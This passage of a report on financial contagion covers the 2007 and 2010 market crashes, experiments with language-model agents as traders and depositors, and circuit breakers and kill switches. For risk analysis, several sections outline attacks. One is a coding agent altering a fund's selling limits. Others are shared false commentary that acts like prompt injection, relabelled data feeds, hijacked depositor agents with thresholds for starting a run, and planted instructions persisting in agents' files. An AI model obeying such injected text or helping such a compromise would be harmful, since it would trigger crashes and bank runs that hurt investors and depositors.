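| Loss of each fund's own money | 17% | 35% |

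After the first sale, each extra £1 million sold forces about £0.4 million of further sales with one fund, £0.8 million with two and £1.2 million with three. With three funds, the second round of sales is therefore bigger than the first. This resembles a reproduction number above 1, although no fund has compromised another. The amount of further selling per £1 million sold falls as the funds shrink.

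The example leaves out buyers. If prices fall 4% without bad news, an investor with cash may see a bargain and buy, and enough such purchases end the spiral. Khandani and Lo think new money from such buyers helped cause the recovery on 10 August. They also cite the economist Markus Brunnermeier, who argued that the expected losses on American mortgages were no larger than the wealth lost in a 2–3% fall in the stock market. On that view, forced selling and shrinking credit did much to turn a moderate loss into a crisis.

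### Thirteen minutes on 6 May 2010

At 2:32 pm in New York on 6 May 2010, a program began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion, for the fund company Waddell & Reed, which wanted to protect shares it owned in case the market fell further. Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day. The main official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which staff at two US regulators, the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, wrote together and released that September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length and adds an analysis of every trade in these contracts.

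The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but it can also mean fast traders are passing the same contracts back and forth. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then resold those contracts to each other and doubled the volume, the program would try to sell 1,800, even though nobody new wanted to buy.

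At first, high-frequency firms and other traders absorbed the sales. But high-frequency firms make money by buying and reselling quickly, and they avoid holding much for long. Kirilenko and colleagues found 16 such accounts, which together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. A larger group of slower market makers, who also buy and resell through the day, never held more than 1,500. The two groups couldn't absorb an order to sell 75,000, and the high-frequency firms were soon trading rapidly among themselves. Shortly before the low point, these firms quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price dropped further.

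By 2:45:28, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Offers to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter or cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. By 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

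Some individual shares kept falling after the futures had turned. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 a minute later. In the 20 minutes from 2:40, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from the shares' starting prices. Many were for ordinary customers, some of whom had left stop-loss orders in place.

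### How much did one order matter?

The order was very large for a single seller but small for the market, at about 1.5% of an average day's trading. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) estimated how far the order should have moved the price, using a formula based on the size of a sale, normal trading volume and price volatility. They tested the formula on several crashes, three of which followed large sales by a single seller, including one in 1987 that the press attributed to George Soros.

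| Seller | Share of an average day's trading | Predicted fall | Actual fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| George Soros, 1987 | 2.3% | 6.3% | 22% |
| Société Générale, 2008 | 27.7% | 10.8% | 9.4% |
| Waddell & Reed, 2010 | 1.5% | 0.6% | 5.1% |

In 2010 the price fell more than eight times as far as the formula predicts. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that speed explains part of the gap. The sales in 1987 and 2010 were unusually fast, and prices recovered within minutes. The French bank Société Générale sold more quietly in 2008, and the price fell about as far as the formula predicts. Three cases are too few to prove this explanation, and other bad news was also pushing prices down in 2008.

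The data company Nanex disputes the official account more directly. It argues that Waddell & Reed's program only posted offers and waited for buyers, so it could not have pushed the price down by accepting lower bids. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who had data on Waddell & Reed's trades, found that the program used this approach for only half of its orders.

In *The Flash Crash* (2019), Menkveld and Yueshen offer another explanation for the size of the fall. Normally, when futures become cheaper than the shares in the index, traders buy the futures and sell the shares, which brings in buyers from other markets. According to an article in INSEAD Knowledge, prices in different markets diverged just before the crash, and the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash. This divergence left Waddell & Reed with only the buyers in the futures market.

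Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, found that a large order in a nervous market is an explanation that fits the data well. They also noticed that some reports of share trades arrived later and later as the crash began. Prices started to recover soon after the delay reached 90 seconds and the system began to label those reports as late. The delay may have led traders to stop buying because they no longer trusted the prices on their screens, or it may only have been a symptom of frantic trading. They also compare the crash with 9 August 2011, when markets were similarly tense and the futures exchange handled a record number of messages, but prices did not collapse in the same way.

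High-frequency firms probably didn't start the crash. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded in an early version of their study that these firms made it worse. In the later version, they say only that the firms' pattern of trading didn't change when prices fell. These findings are compatible, because a program that trades as usual can still add to a crash. Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". The order probably started the steep part of the fall, but it probably wouldn't have done so in a calm market with the usual number of buyers.

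### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, police in London arrested the trader Navinder Sarao. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, or misleading other traders by placing orders he planned to cancel. Sarao had placed large orders to sell the same futures at prices above the market, where anyone was unlikely to accept them. Other traders could see the orders and might have thought that many people wanted to sell.

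Sarao initially faced 22 charges. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and was expected to surrender nearly $13 million, according to Morris (2016). He had spent four months in jail after his arrest. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention because he had helped the government find other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

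His guilty plea doesn't establish that he caused the crash, and Aldrich and colleagues think it "highly unlikely" that he did. They tested on a variety of days whether large orders far from the current price predicted later price movements, and found little or no effect. Such orders did build up in the hour before the crash, however, and Aldrich and colleagues can't rule out that some trading programs reacted to them by leaving the market, because the programs' designs are secret.

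### Three reasons to sell together

Funds that hold the same shares can cause each other losses even if they have nothing else in common, including their models. When one fund sells, it pushes down the price of those shares, and the others lose money.

Funds that follow the same rules make the same trades independently, which is a correlated response. Two funds with the same model and data will buy the same shares on the same morning, even if their portfolios had nothing in common the day before. Funds with different models may still trade alike if those models learn from the same data.

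Traders with different holdings and models can still affect each other if they react to price changes in the same way. A fund that owns oil companies and a fund that owns banks may both have to sell when the market drops 3%, because their lenders set similar limits. This is contagion too, because each fund's sales lower prices for the other.

All of these causes contributed to the selling in August 2007. Shared rules had led the funds to buy the same shares over several years. A forced sale then caused them losses on those shares, and their limits on losses and debt made them sell too. Shared holdings mattered less to the high-frequency firms in May 2010 because those firms held very little. They and the market makers stopped buying because each could hold only a small position.

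The remedies also differ. Supervisors could find shared holdings by comparing portfolios, and shared rules by asking which firms use the same models and data. They would need the terms of loans and the settings of trading programs to find shared reactions to price. Giving every fund a different AI model would not address identical limits on debt.

### What automated traders do on ordinary days

Automated traders usually make markets work better. Suppose the best offer to buy a share is £9.95 and the best offer to sell is £10.05. An investor who buys and immediately sells loses 10p. If an automated firm offers to buy at £9.99 and sell at £10.01, the investor loses only 2p. Competition between such firms tends to narrow the gap between the buying and selling prices, called the spread, and makes it easier to find a buyer or seller at short notice.

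The strategy that Khandani and Lo simulated also steadies prices, because it buys shares that others are selling. They suggest that the growth of such trading may help explain why American share prices had become less volatile over the previous decade. A ban would therefore remove a steadying influence every day to guard against crashes that are rare.

High-frequency firms use liquidity (the ability to trade quickly without moving the price much) as well as supplying it. In the three days before the May 2010 crash, the high-frequency accounts that Kirilenko and colleagues studied did about 34% of the trading in the S&P 500 futures. In roughly half of that trading, they accepted somebody else's offer, often just before the price moved in their favour, which costs slower traders money.

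The firms could also stop trading whenever they liked. Certain traders on the New York Stock Exchange had a duty to keep buying and selling in difficult conditions, but hedge funds had no such duty, and neither did anyone in the S&P 500 futures market. A duty might have kept more buyers in the market, but a small firm still wouldn't have had enough money to absorb a $4.1 billion order. Firms would also charge more on ordinary days if they had to keep trading through large losses.

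### What an attacker would need

An attacker who wanted to start a similar crash might need to compromise only one large seller, because other firms' systems already respond to falling prices. Hundreds of firms could lose money even if the attack's reproduction number were zero, meaning that it spread to no other system.

The most obvious target is the program that carries out a large fund's orders. Waddell & Reed's program had no limit on price or time, and an attacker could remove such limits from another fund's program. The fund would also need enough shares or futures to sell, or enough credit to sell futures it didn't own. Few firms plan to let AI agents execute trades, but a coding agent that helps maintain the selling program might be able to change the settings.

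The attacker could also leave the selling to the victim. In 2008, Société Générale sold huge positions after discovering that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had built them up without permission. An attacker who secretly used a fund's account to make large bets with borrowed money could force the fund into a similar sale, and its managers would be right to sell. They could reduce the damage by selling slowly, if their lenders gave them time.

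Large sales usually don't cause crashes, so the attacker would also need luck, or the patience to wait for a fragile market. Nervous markets and a shortage of buyers made the 2010 order far more damaging. Anyone can watch for these conditions in public prices, but choosing the worst day to disrupt bank payments takes inside knowledge. Even in a fragile market, the damage might not be systemic. Neither the 2007 sell-off nor the 2010 crash stopped payments or insurance, and most prices soon recovered. A similar sale would be more dangerous if it ruined funds that owed large sums to already weak banks.

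Investigators might take a long time to recognise an attack, because a compromised program and a fund that urgently needs cash can produce the same trades. The official report on the 2010 crash took nearly five months, even though Waddell & Reed's order was genuine and the regulators could see who had traded. An attacker who had bet on the fall beforehand could make money even if prices recovered within half an hour. That bet might be easier to trace than the break-in, because somebody would have to collect the profit.

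## Language-model agents as investors and depositors: what experiments find

The trading programs of 2007 and 2010 followed rules that people had written, and investigators could ask to see them. Nobody writes down in advance how a language model will respond to news, so researchers have to put models in a market and watch what they do. These markets have so far been simulated, because few firms let language models trade on their own.

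One study found that language models follow the crowd less than people do. Another found that models make similar mistakes at the same time, and a third found that they can disagree even when given identical instructions. These findings can all be true because the studies tested different things.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

In 2009, the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino published an experiment with 32 professionals from financial firms in London, who played a trading game in groups of eight. An imaginary asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds, and the players take turns trading it. Each player sees a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, that is right 70% of the time. Everyone sees the earlier trades and the price, which a computer adjusts after each trade. Players are herding if they ignore their own signal and do what most earlier players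 did.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated the game with language models in place of the professionals. Both are Federal Reserve economists, writing in a personal capacity. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro, and in each run one model played all the traders.

The game has two versions. In one, the price fully reflects past trades, so players always do best by following their own signals. In the other, the computer sets the price as if there has probably been no news, so the price moves too little after each trade. Past trades then contain information that the price doesn't reflect, and players can do better by herding.

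Hansen and Lee (2026), in a revision of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, give an example from the second version. After four purchases, one sale and one turn without a trade, the price was 62. The earlier trades implied that the asset was worth about 83 on average, even to someone with a bad signal, so buying was the profitable choice. Claude 3.7 considered only its own signal, valued the asset at 30 and chose to sell.

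| Share of decisions | People, price keeps up | Models, price keeps up | People, price lags | Models, price lags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed own signal fully | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Herded | About 5% | 0% | About 6% | 0% |
| Traded against the crowd whatever the signal | About 9% | 9% | About 2% | 0% |
| Refused to trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0.1% | 17% | 0% |

The figures for how often people herded are estimates, because the original study didn't give enough detail to calculate them exactly. If they are roughly right, the professionals hardly herded either. The bigger difference is that the professionals often refused to trade, which the models almost never did. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models act on the information they receive than that they would end herding in markets.

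Ignoring the crowd also cost the models money. When the price lagged, herding was the best move in 37% of their decisions, but they did not herd in any of them. Hansen and Lee then used the prompt to tell the models whenever herding was the best move. The models now herded in 47% of decisions, out of the 82% in which it would have paid, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 lire, the game's currency. Asking a model to act as a professional who maximises the firm's profits made little difference.

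No firm can tell its agents when herding will be profitable, because nobody outside a laboratory knows. But if a firm trained an agent on past profits, the agent might learn to follow the crowd without being asked. Hansen and Lee simulated how this might affect prices over 100 trades. With agents that knew when to herd, the final price was within 0.13 of the true value in three-quarters of runs. In the worst run, the error was close to the maximum of 100, because a herd had formed on a wrong signal and each new trader had good reason to join it.

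### What the averages hide

Most of these figures are averages across four models that newer ones have since replaced. The averaging can be a bigger problem than the models' age because it hides differences between them. When the prompt told them to herd, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 did so in 75% of decisions, while Nova Pro never did.

In the clearest example, Hansen and Lee changed the colours of the signals. The models behaved much as before when green meant good news and red meant bad, but when the colours were reversed, they bought on bad news and sold on good news in about a quarter of decisions. That result came from Claude 3.5, which got every decision wrong even though the instructions explained the colours. Claude 3.7 behaved much the same whatever the colours.

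An error rate of 25% would be tolerable if four models had equal shares of the market, because the other three could trade against the one that misread the news. But if every firm used Claude 3.5, they would all buy on bad news. Each run used only one model, so the experiment did not test how different models trade with each other.

Nobody was attacking the models in this test, but it suggests that an attacker who controlled a data feed might be able to influence some models just by changing how the feed labels its numbers. The numbers themselves could stay accurate, and the firm's staff might see nothing wrong with the data.

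### More capable models, more similar mistakes

Each trader in Hansen and Lee's game receives a separate signal, whereas real traders often read the same news. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the share's estimated value, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. They then removed the part of each model's decisions explained by the gap between price and estimated value, and compared what was left.

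The leftovers were more alike when both models scored higher on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference. A bank that switches to another company's model to avoid sharing its competitors' mistakes may therefore gain less than it expects.

As with insurance claims, independent errors cancel out in a large group and shared errors don't. If *N* models each have errors with variance σ² (a measure of how widely they scatter), and the average correlation between them is ρ, then:

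variance of the average error = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *N*]

As *N* grows, the second part shrinks toward zero, leaving only the first. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a lower limit of 0.010 for any number of models. If the models had been independent, using 100 of them would have reduced the variance to about 0.0002.

The link with capability is tentative for several reasons. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent and the statistical tests probably overstate the certainty. A weak model that answers erratically will also differ from every other model without adding useful variety. The leftovers can include sensible reactions, for example to analysts' opinions, so some of the similarity may come from several models being right. The paper's two tests of capability also sometimes disagree. GPT-5.4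 nano is second from bottom on one and third from top on the other.

### When every agent reads the same false commentary

Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for one share over 100 rounds. The share's true value started at $100, rose to $120 after a third of the rounds and fell to $90 after two-thirds. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were copies of one language model.

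When the agents had accurate information, the price stayed closer to the true value as they replaced more of the random traders. In a market with only agents, the price was still off by about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it traded most cautiously when it saw a wrong price.

The researchers then gave every agent, in every round, eight comments claiming that the estimate of the share's value was 25–30% too high and telling agents to trade on a lower figure. Suppose the estimate is correct at $120 and the share trades at $100. An agent that believes the comments would value the share at no more than $96 and sell it, even though it is underpriced. In a market made up entirely of agents, the average error was five to seven times what it had been with only random traders.

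| Model | Trades in the right direction, mixed commentary | Trades in the right direction, false commentary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 42% |

Sonnet did worse than chance. Of the results in the three studies, this is the closest to an attack. The false comments corrupt what the agents read, much as the hijacked AP account did in 2013. They also tell the agents what to do, so they resemble a prompt injection. But the agents are not compromised, and none infects another.

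However, the simulation makes the attack easy, because all the comments agree, nobody corrects them for 100 rounds, and no people or differently informed agents trade against the error. By contrast, the AP's false message lasted only minutes before others contradicted it. Each simulated market also contained a single language model, so the experiment can't show whether a mixture of models would have been less affected by the comments. The researchers expect a mixture wouldn't help much, because a false story that everyone reads affects every model.

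### When the right choice depends on everyone else

An investor with perfect information about an investment sometimes still has to guess what others will do. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tested AI agents in a game that poses this problem.

Suppose 50 investors each hold one share in a fund, and 30 of them can take their money out early. Anyone who leaves gets 1. The fund must sell assets at a discount, so it sells 1.25 worth of assets to pay each investor who leaves, and those who stay bear the loss. The remaining assets then grow by 20%. An investor who stays gets 1.20 if nobody leaves, 1 if 20 others leave and 0.79 if all 29 others who can leave do so. Staying is therefore the better choice only if fewer than 20 others leave.

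If the fund is going to lose money, everyone should leave, and if it will grow by more than about half, everyone should stay. Both kinds of AI agent in the experiment got these easy cases right. They behaved differently when growth was between those two levels, where everyone staying and everyone leaving are both stable outcomes.

The first kind used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error which action has worked best. After 500,000 rounds of practice, these agents all left the fund if it would grow by less than about 12%, and all stayed otherwise.

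The second kind was a language model, DeepSeek R1. The researchers ran 30 copies with identical instructions. Some copies predicted that the others would choose the outcome that was best for everyone, so they stayed. Others planned for the worst case and left. The researchers had set the model to vary its answers as little as possible, but tiny differences in computation still led the copies to reason differently.

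Giving each copy a slightly different private estimate of the fund's strength made their reasoning more alike. All 30 now decided to leave if their estimate fell below a cut-off, and assumed that the others would do the same. With a fund that would grow by 10%, 14 stayed and 16 left, but only because their estimates differed. Economists have published a lot about games with private estimates, and some copies recognised this one as a textbook problem. A depositor's agent that reads a worrying headline may not recognise the problem as readily.

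Anand and colleagues then turned the fund into a gamble that would either double investors' money or pay nothing, with the same average return. The language model calculated the average and behaved almost exactly as before. The Q-learning agents left far too readily, and kept leaving until the chance of doubling their money reached roughly 85%. Each time the fund paid nothing, they lowered their estimate of the value of staying, and once they stopped staying, they rarely saw the results that would have corrected it.

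Fewer copies of the language model left when the researchers removed every mention of funds and investors and described only abstract payoffs. The researchers suggest that financial language may bring out a caution that the model acquired in training. The company behind a popular agent writes the standing instructions for every user's copy, so a small change to their wording could make millions of agents more cautious on the same day.

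### Why the findings differ

Hansen and Lee measured whether agents copy each other, while Ross and colleagues measured whether agents act alike, which can happen without copying. Agents that always follow their own signals never herd, but they will still buy or sell together if they all have the same signal.

In the trading game, each signal is wrong 30% of the time. If eight agents each follow a separate signal, the chance that all eight are wrong is 0.3⁸, or about one in 15,000. If they share one signal, the chance is 30%, even though the agents behave the same way in both cases. In the revised version of their paper, Hansen and Lee say that traders who use AI to interpret the news may end up with more similar signals.

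In the fund game, the agents' decisions change each other's payoffs, so even well-informed agents can disagree about what to do.

| Experiment | What the agents knew | Did it involve a compromise? | How harm could arise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trading game | A separate signal each | No | Herding, which the models avoided unless told to herd |
| 64 scenarios | The same facts | No | Correlated response |
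| Market with false commentary | The same false claims | Yes, of the shared information | Correlated response to the false claims |
| Fund game | The same facts, or slightly different estimates | No | Contagion, because each withdrawal costs those who stay |

In *Project Logos* (2026), the BIS and its partners, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, will put language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. They want to see how the agents interpret information, allocate money and respond to limits over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. The BIS was launching the project in June 2026 and described it as ongoing, without any results. The project's stated aims concern correlated responses and don't include studying attacks, although a simulated market would be a good place to test one.

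Officials have issued warnings without waiting for experimental results. On 16 November, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr gave his fourth speech on AI in a year, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he said that traders who rely on a few models with overlapping training data could react to news in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or manipulated inputs could then disrupt markets. Of these two causes, manipulated inputs are the one that involves a compromise.

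Jonathan Hall, who has served on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, also warned about trading agents the same month. He had argued in a 2024 speech that trading programs based on neural networks could make markets brittle and highly correlated. The experiments by Ross and colleagues support the claim about correlation better than the claim about brittleness, since the agents kept prices accurate until somebody gave them all the same false story.

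### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed to raise capital. The next day its customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and were waiting to withdraw about $100 billion more. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

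The run involved no attacker or AI agent, so it is evidence about agents only by analogy. It does show how quickly people can empty a bank on their own. Many customers knew each other or shared investors, some of whom told companies to move their money, which they could do online in minutes.

Leaving was also sensible for most of them. American deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per customer at each bank, and about 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits by value were uninsured. The bonds the bank held had lost much of their value as interest rates rose. Two days after the bank closed, the government promised to repay every depositor in full, but customers couldn't have counted on that when they left.

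A calm, well-informed agent acting for one of these companies would therefore probably have moved the money too, possibly before noon. An agent that resists panic helps only when the panic is unfounded, because withdrawing from an insolvent bank can be, as Hansen and Lee argue, both rational for the customer and justified for the system.

### Would agents speed up a run or calm it?

EconoTimes reports that Barr is concerned agents could detect a better interest rate or signs of strain at a bank and move deposits automatically, which would leave banks and regulators less time to respond. *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026), an account of Barr's speech in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, says a run could then take minutes. It adds that about 87% of respondents in the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* named AI as a main risk. That figure measures how worried respondents are, not how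 likely a run is.

Agents make withdrawals cheaper as well as faster, so a smaller chance of bank failure is enough to justify one. Suppose a company has $1 million in a bank, $750,000 of it uninsured, and would lose 20% of the uninsured part, or $150,000, if the bank failed. If moving the money takes up $150 of the finance director's time, it's worth doing only when the chance of failure is above one in 1,000. If an agent can do it for $1, that threshold falls to one in 150,000.

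If moving the money costs that little, an agent might do it several times a year over rumours that a finance director would ignore. It could also move the money for a slightly better interest rate, since an extra 0.1% on $1 million is worth $1,000 a year. The bank loses the cash even though such a withdrawal isn't a run, and other agents might mistake the outflow for a sign of trouble.

The same calculation explains why deposit insurance could keep agents from withdrawing money. A household with $50,000 in an insured account loses nothing if the bank fails, though it may have to wait for the money. An agent that understands this should leave the money in the account, whereas a frightened person might not. But an agent that overlooks the insurance could withdraw the money needlessly, and one that forgets the customer's other account at the same bank could leave uninsured money there.

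Better information would help strong banks and could hurt weak ones. In the experiments by Anand and colleagues, language models with very precise estimates switched sharply from leaving to staying at the cut-off. Depositors' agents that did the same would ignore false rumours about a healthy bank. But if a weak bank slipped below the cut-off, nearly all would withdraw at once, and the bank would lose the slow or inattentive customers who normally give it time to find cash.

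A service that adjusts its agents according to past losses could make them as quick to withdraw as the Q-learning agents. After one bank failure, they might move customers' money out of sound banks for years and never learn that it would have been safe there.

As in trading, agents that share a design pose a greater risk because they may all act the same way at once. Suppose a bank has £1.5 billion in cash and £10 billion in deposits, held by a million customers with £10,000 each. If a fifth of the customers use the same agent and it decides that the bank is unsafe, they withdraw £2 billion and the bank runs out of cash. If those customers are instead split equally among ten different agents and only one decides that the bank is unsafe, the bank loses £200 million, which it can easily pay. This protection fails if the other nine agents treat the first withdrawals as a reason to leave.

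Experts interviewed in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) think technical hurdles and depositors' inertia will keep Meta's Muse or another agent from moving consumers' deposits on a large scale any time soon. That seems right for households. If 10 million Muse users each let it move $5,000, the total would be $50 billion, more than Silicon Valley Bank lost in a day. But the money would come from many banks, and nearly all of it would be insured.

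Companies are a more likely source of a fast bank run than households. They hold large uninsured balances, and many already employ people to move cash to wherever it is safest or earns the most. An agent that does this job for hundreds of companies at the same bank would be more dangerous than one with millions of household users.

### How many agents would an attacker need?

All of this could happen without a compromise, but an attacker could also start a run by spreading a false report that many agents read, as in the market with false commentary. Or the attacker could hijack some customers' agents and make them withdraw, so that the others react to real withdrawals.

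Nobody has tested the second method, but the payoffs in the fund game show how many hijacked agents it would take. The table gives the number of withdrawals after which each of the other active investors would do better by leaving.

| Growth of the fund if everyone stays | Withdrawals needed, out of 30 active investors |
| --- | --- |
| 4% | 7 |
| 10% | 14 |
| 20% | 21 |
| 40% | 27 |

With the weakest fund, an attacker who controlled seven agents could give the other 23 a good reason to leave, if they found out in time. Only the seven would be compromised, so the reproduction number would be zero. With the strongest fund, the attacker would have to hijack nearly all the agents, so few others would remain who could be frightened into leaving.

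A bank may not be able to tell hijacked agents from legitimate ones. According to EconoTimes, Barr said major banks had found agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable authorisation, or without confirmation that the actions matched what customers had asked for. Some of these attempts may be attacks, and others may come from agents whose owners gave them a password.

A bank can normally block such an agent and phone the customer, but during a run it has no time for thousands of calls. It may be helping a thief if it lets the transfers through, but if it blocks them, customers will hear that the bank is refusing withdrawals, and their agents may treat that as a reason to leave.

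## Proposals to stop the spread: circuit breakers, kill switches and recovery plans

A bank that blocks suspicious withdrawals during a run may make the run worse. Larger emergency measures also have a drawback, because stopping automated systems stops their useful work too. In her June speech, Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised six measures that could limit the damage from AI, mostly as questions for authorities to consider.

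During an emergency, a circuit breaker would pause trading when prices move too far too fast, and a kill switch would immediately stop an automated system or a whole class of them. Stress tests would show beforehand what happens if several firms fail together. The remaining measures would help an affected bank serve its customers: a completely separate backup system, a way to rebuild its main systems on clean machines, and an arrangement for another bank to take over its basic functions.

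Breeden gave no timings, so those in the table are rough judgements based on the earlier cases.

| Measure | Route it would cut | How quickly it must work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | Falling prices | Seconds to minutes |
| Kill switch | Messages between agents, delegated access, automated selling | Seconds to minutes |
| Stress test of several firms | None by itself | Months before an attack |
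| Separate backup system | Shared supplier | Minutes for trading, hours for payments |
| Rebuild on clean machines | An intruder's lasting access | Days |
| Another bank takes over basic functions | Missed payments | Hours |

None of these measures would correct a false news report or a wrong price that many machines had read.

### Pausing a market

A circuit breaker gives traders time to check the news, find cash and place orders to buy. Nobody has to identify the cause of a fall first, so it would work the same way after an attack as after bad news. In May 2010, prices began to recover after a pause of only five seconds. But traders who fear being locked in have a reason to sell before a pause starts. Economists call this the magnet effect.

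Suppose a fund must pay customers £10 million this evening. The market is already down 6%, and the exchange will close for the day if the fall reaches 7%. Without that rule, the fund would sell in small lots through the afternoon. But the exchange could close before it finishes, so the fund sells everything immediately, which pushes the market closer to 7%.

China introduced a breaker of this kind in January 2016. Trading paused for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, fell 5%, and closed for the day if it fell 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index hit the 7% limit about seven minutes after the pause ended. On 7 January it hit that limit about two minutes after the pause, and the market was open for only about a quarter of an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

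Those two days look like a magnet effect, but investors had other reasons to sell. The currency was falling, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Shanghai's main index lost more than a fifth of its value that month, and about half of the fall came after the regulator dropped the rule.

American exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, pause it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. The 7% limit stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the index never reached the 13% limit. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the pauses had worked as intended. It found no significant "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a pause and push prices down faster. But the exchanges were judging their own rule, and the index still closed down 12% on 16 March, one of the four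 days. The evidence that the pauses did little harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that they helped.

The distance between the limits may explain part of the contrast. After the first pause, a further fall of two percentage points would stop Chinese traders from selling for the rest of the day, compared with 13 points for American traders. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) found in a mathematical model that a breaker can make prices more volatile near the limit and the market more likely to reach it. AI agents trained on past crashes might all learn to sell early, which would strengthen the effect.

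Pausing trading in some assets but not others can also distort prices. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading in individual shares and exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, nearly 1,300 times. Traders struggled to value a fund while some of the shares it held were paused, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. A circuit breaker for AI agents would have to cover linked markets together, including some in other countries. Crypto markets, which never close, would be especially hard to include.

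### Switching off a faulty model

Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported in September that Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, wanted a kill switch for AI before new rules arrived.

A fault at the American broker Knight Capital shows how little time there may be to use a kill switch. Knight had updated the software on seven of its eight trading servers, and on 1 August 2012 old code on the eighth began sending unwanted orders. In 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades and lost over $460 million, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the losses built up evenly, stopping after five minutes would have saved about $400 million. Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new software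 from the seven servers that were working properly.

Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders immediately. Switching off every agent that uses a particular model is harder, because the agents work for many firms and some firms don't know which model their rented products use. The model's supplier could switch it off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June, but that would also stop the uncompromised agents.

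The Bank of England and the FCA run the AI Consortium, a discussion group with members from banks, technology companies and universities. One of its workshops studies how AI could change contagion. At a meeting in February, members discussed whether agents might act too quickly for existing kill switches and circuit breakers (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). The minutes record individual members' opinions, not Bank or FCA policy.

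At the reproduction number of 1.6 from the earlier example, the twentieth round produces about 12,000 new cases. Staff have most of a day to act before then if each round takes an hour, but only 20 minutes if each takes a minute, which may be too short for a committee to meet.

Stopping AI agents can also remove buyers. Suppose investors want to sell £100 million of shares and buy £90 million at the current price, and AI agents account for £40 million of the selling and £60 million of the buying. Stopping the agents would leave £60 million of selling and £30 million of buying, so the gap would grow from £10 million to £30 million.

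| | Wish to sell | Wish to buy | Shares without a buyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No kill switch | £100 million | £90 million | £10 million |
| Stop all agents | £60 million | £30 million | £30 million |
| Stop only the faulty agents | £70 million | £85 million | None |

In the last row, the faulty agents accounted for £30 million of the selling and £5 million of the buying. A precise switch removes the shortage of buyers, while a broad one triples it. But a precise switch takes longer to use, because someone has to work out which agents are faulty while prices are falling.

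Some members of the Consortium worried that a kill switch could disrupt payments across the financial system. Payments from the affected banks fell by half on the first day of the earlier attack on a payments supplier, which gives a sense of the scale. Even stopping one agent can leave a job unfinished. If a company's agent has moved £10 million out of one bank and is about to pay wages from another, switching it off between the two steps leaves the staff unpaid. Engineers would therefore have to decide in advance which tasks an agent should complete before it stops.

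A switch that can stop every bank's agents would also be a valuable target, because an attacker who gained control of it could cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Requiring approval from two separate organisations would make such an attack harder but also slow the response. Switching compromised agents back on is risky too, because a planted instruction may remain in the files they read.

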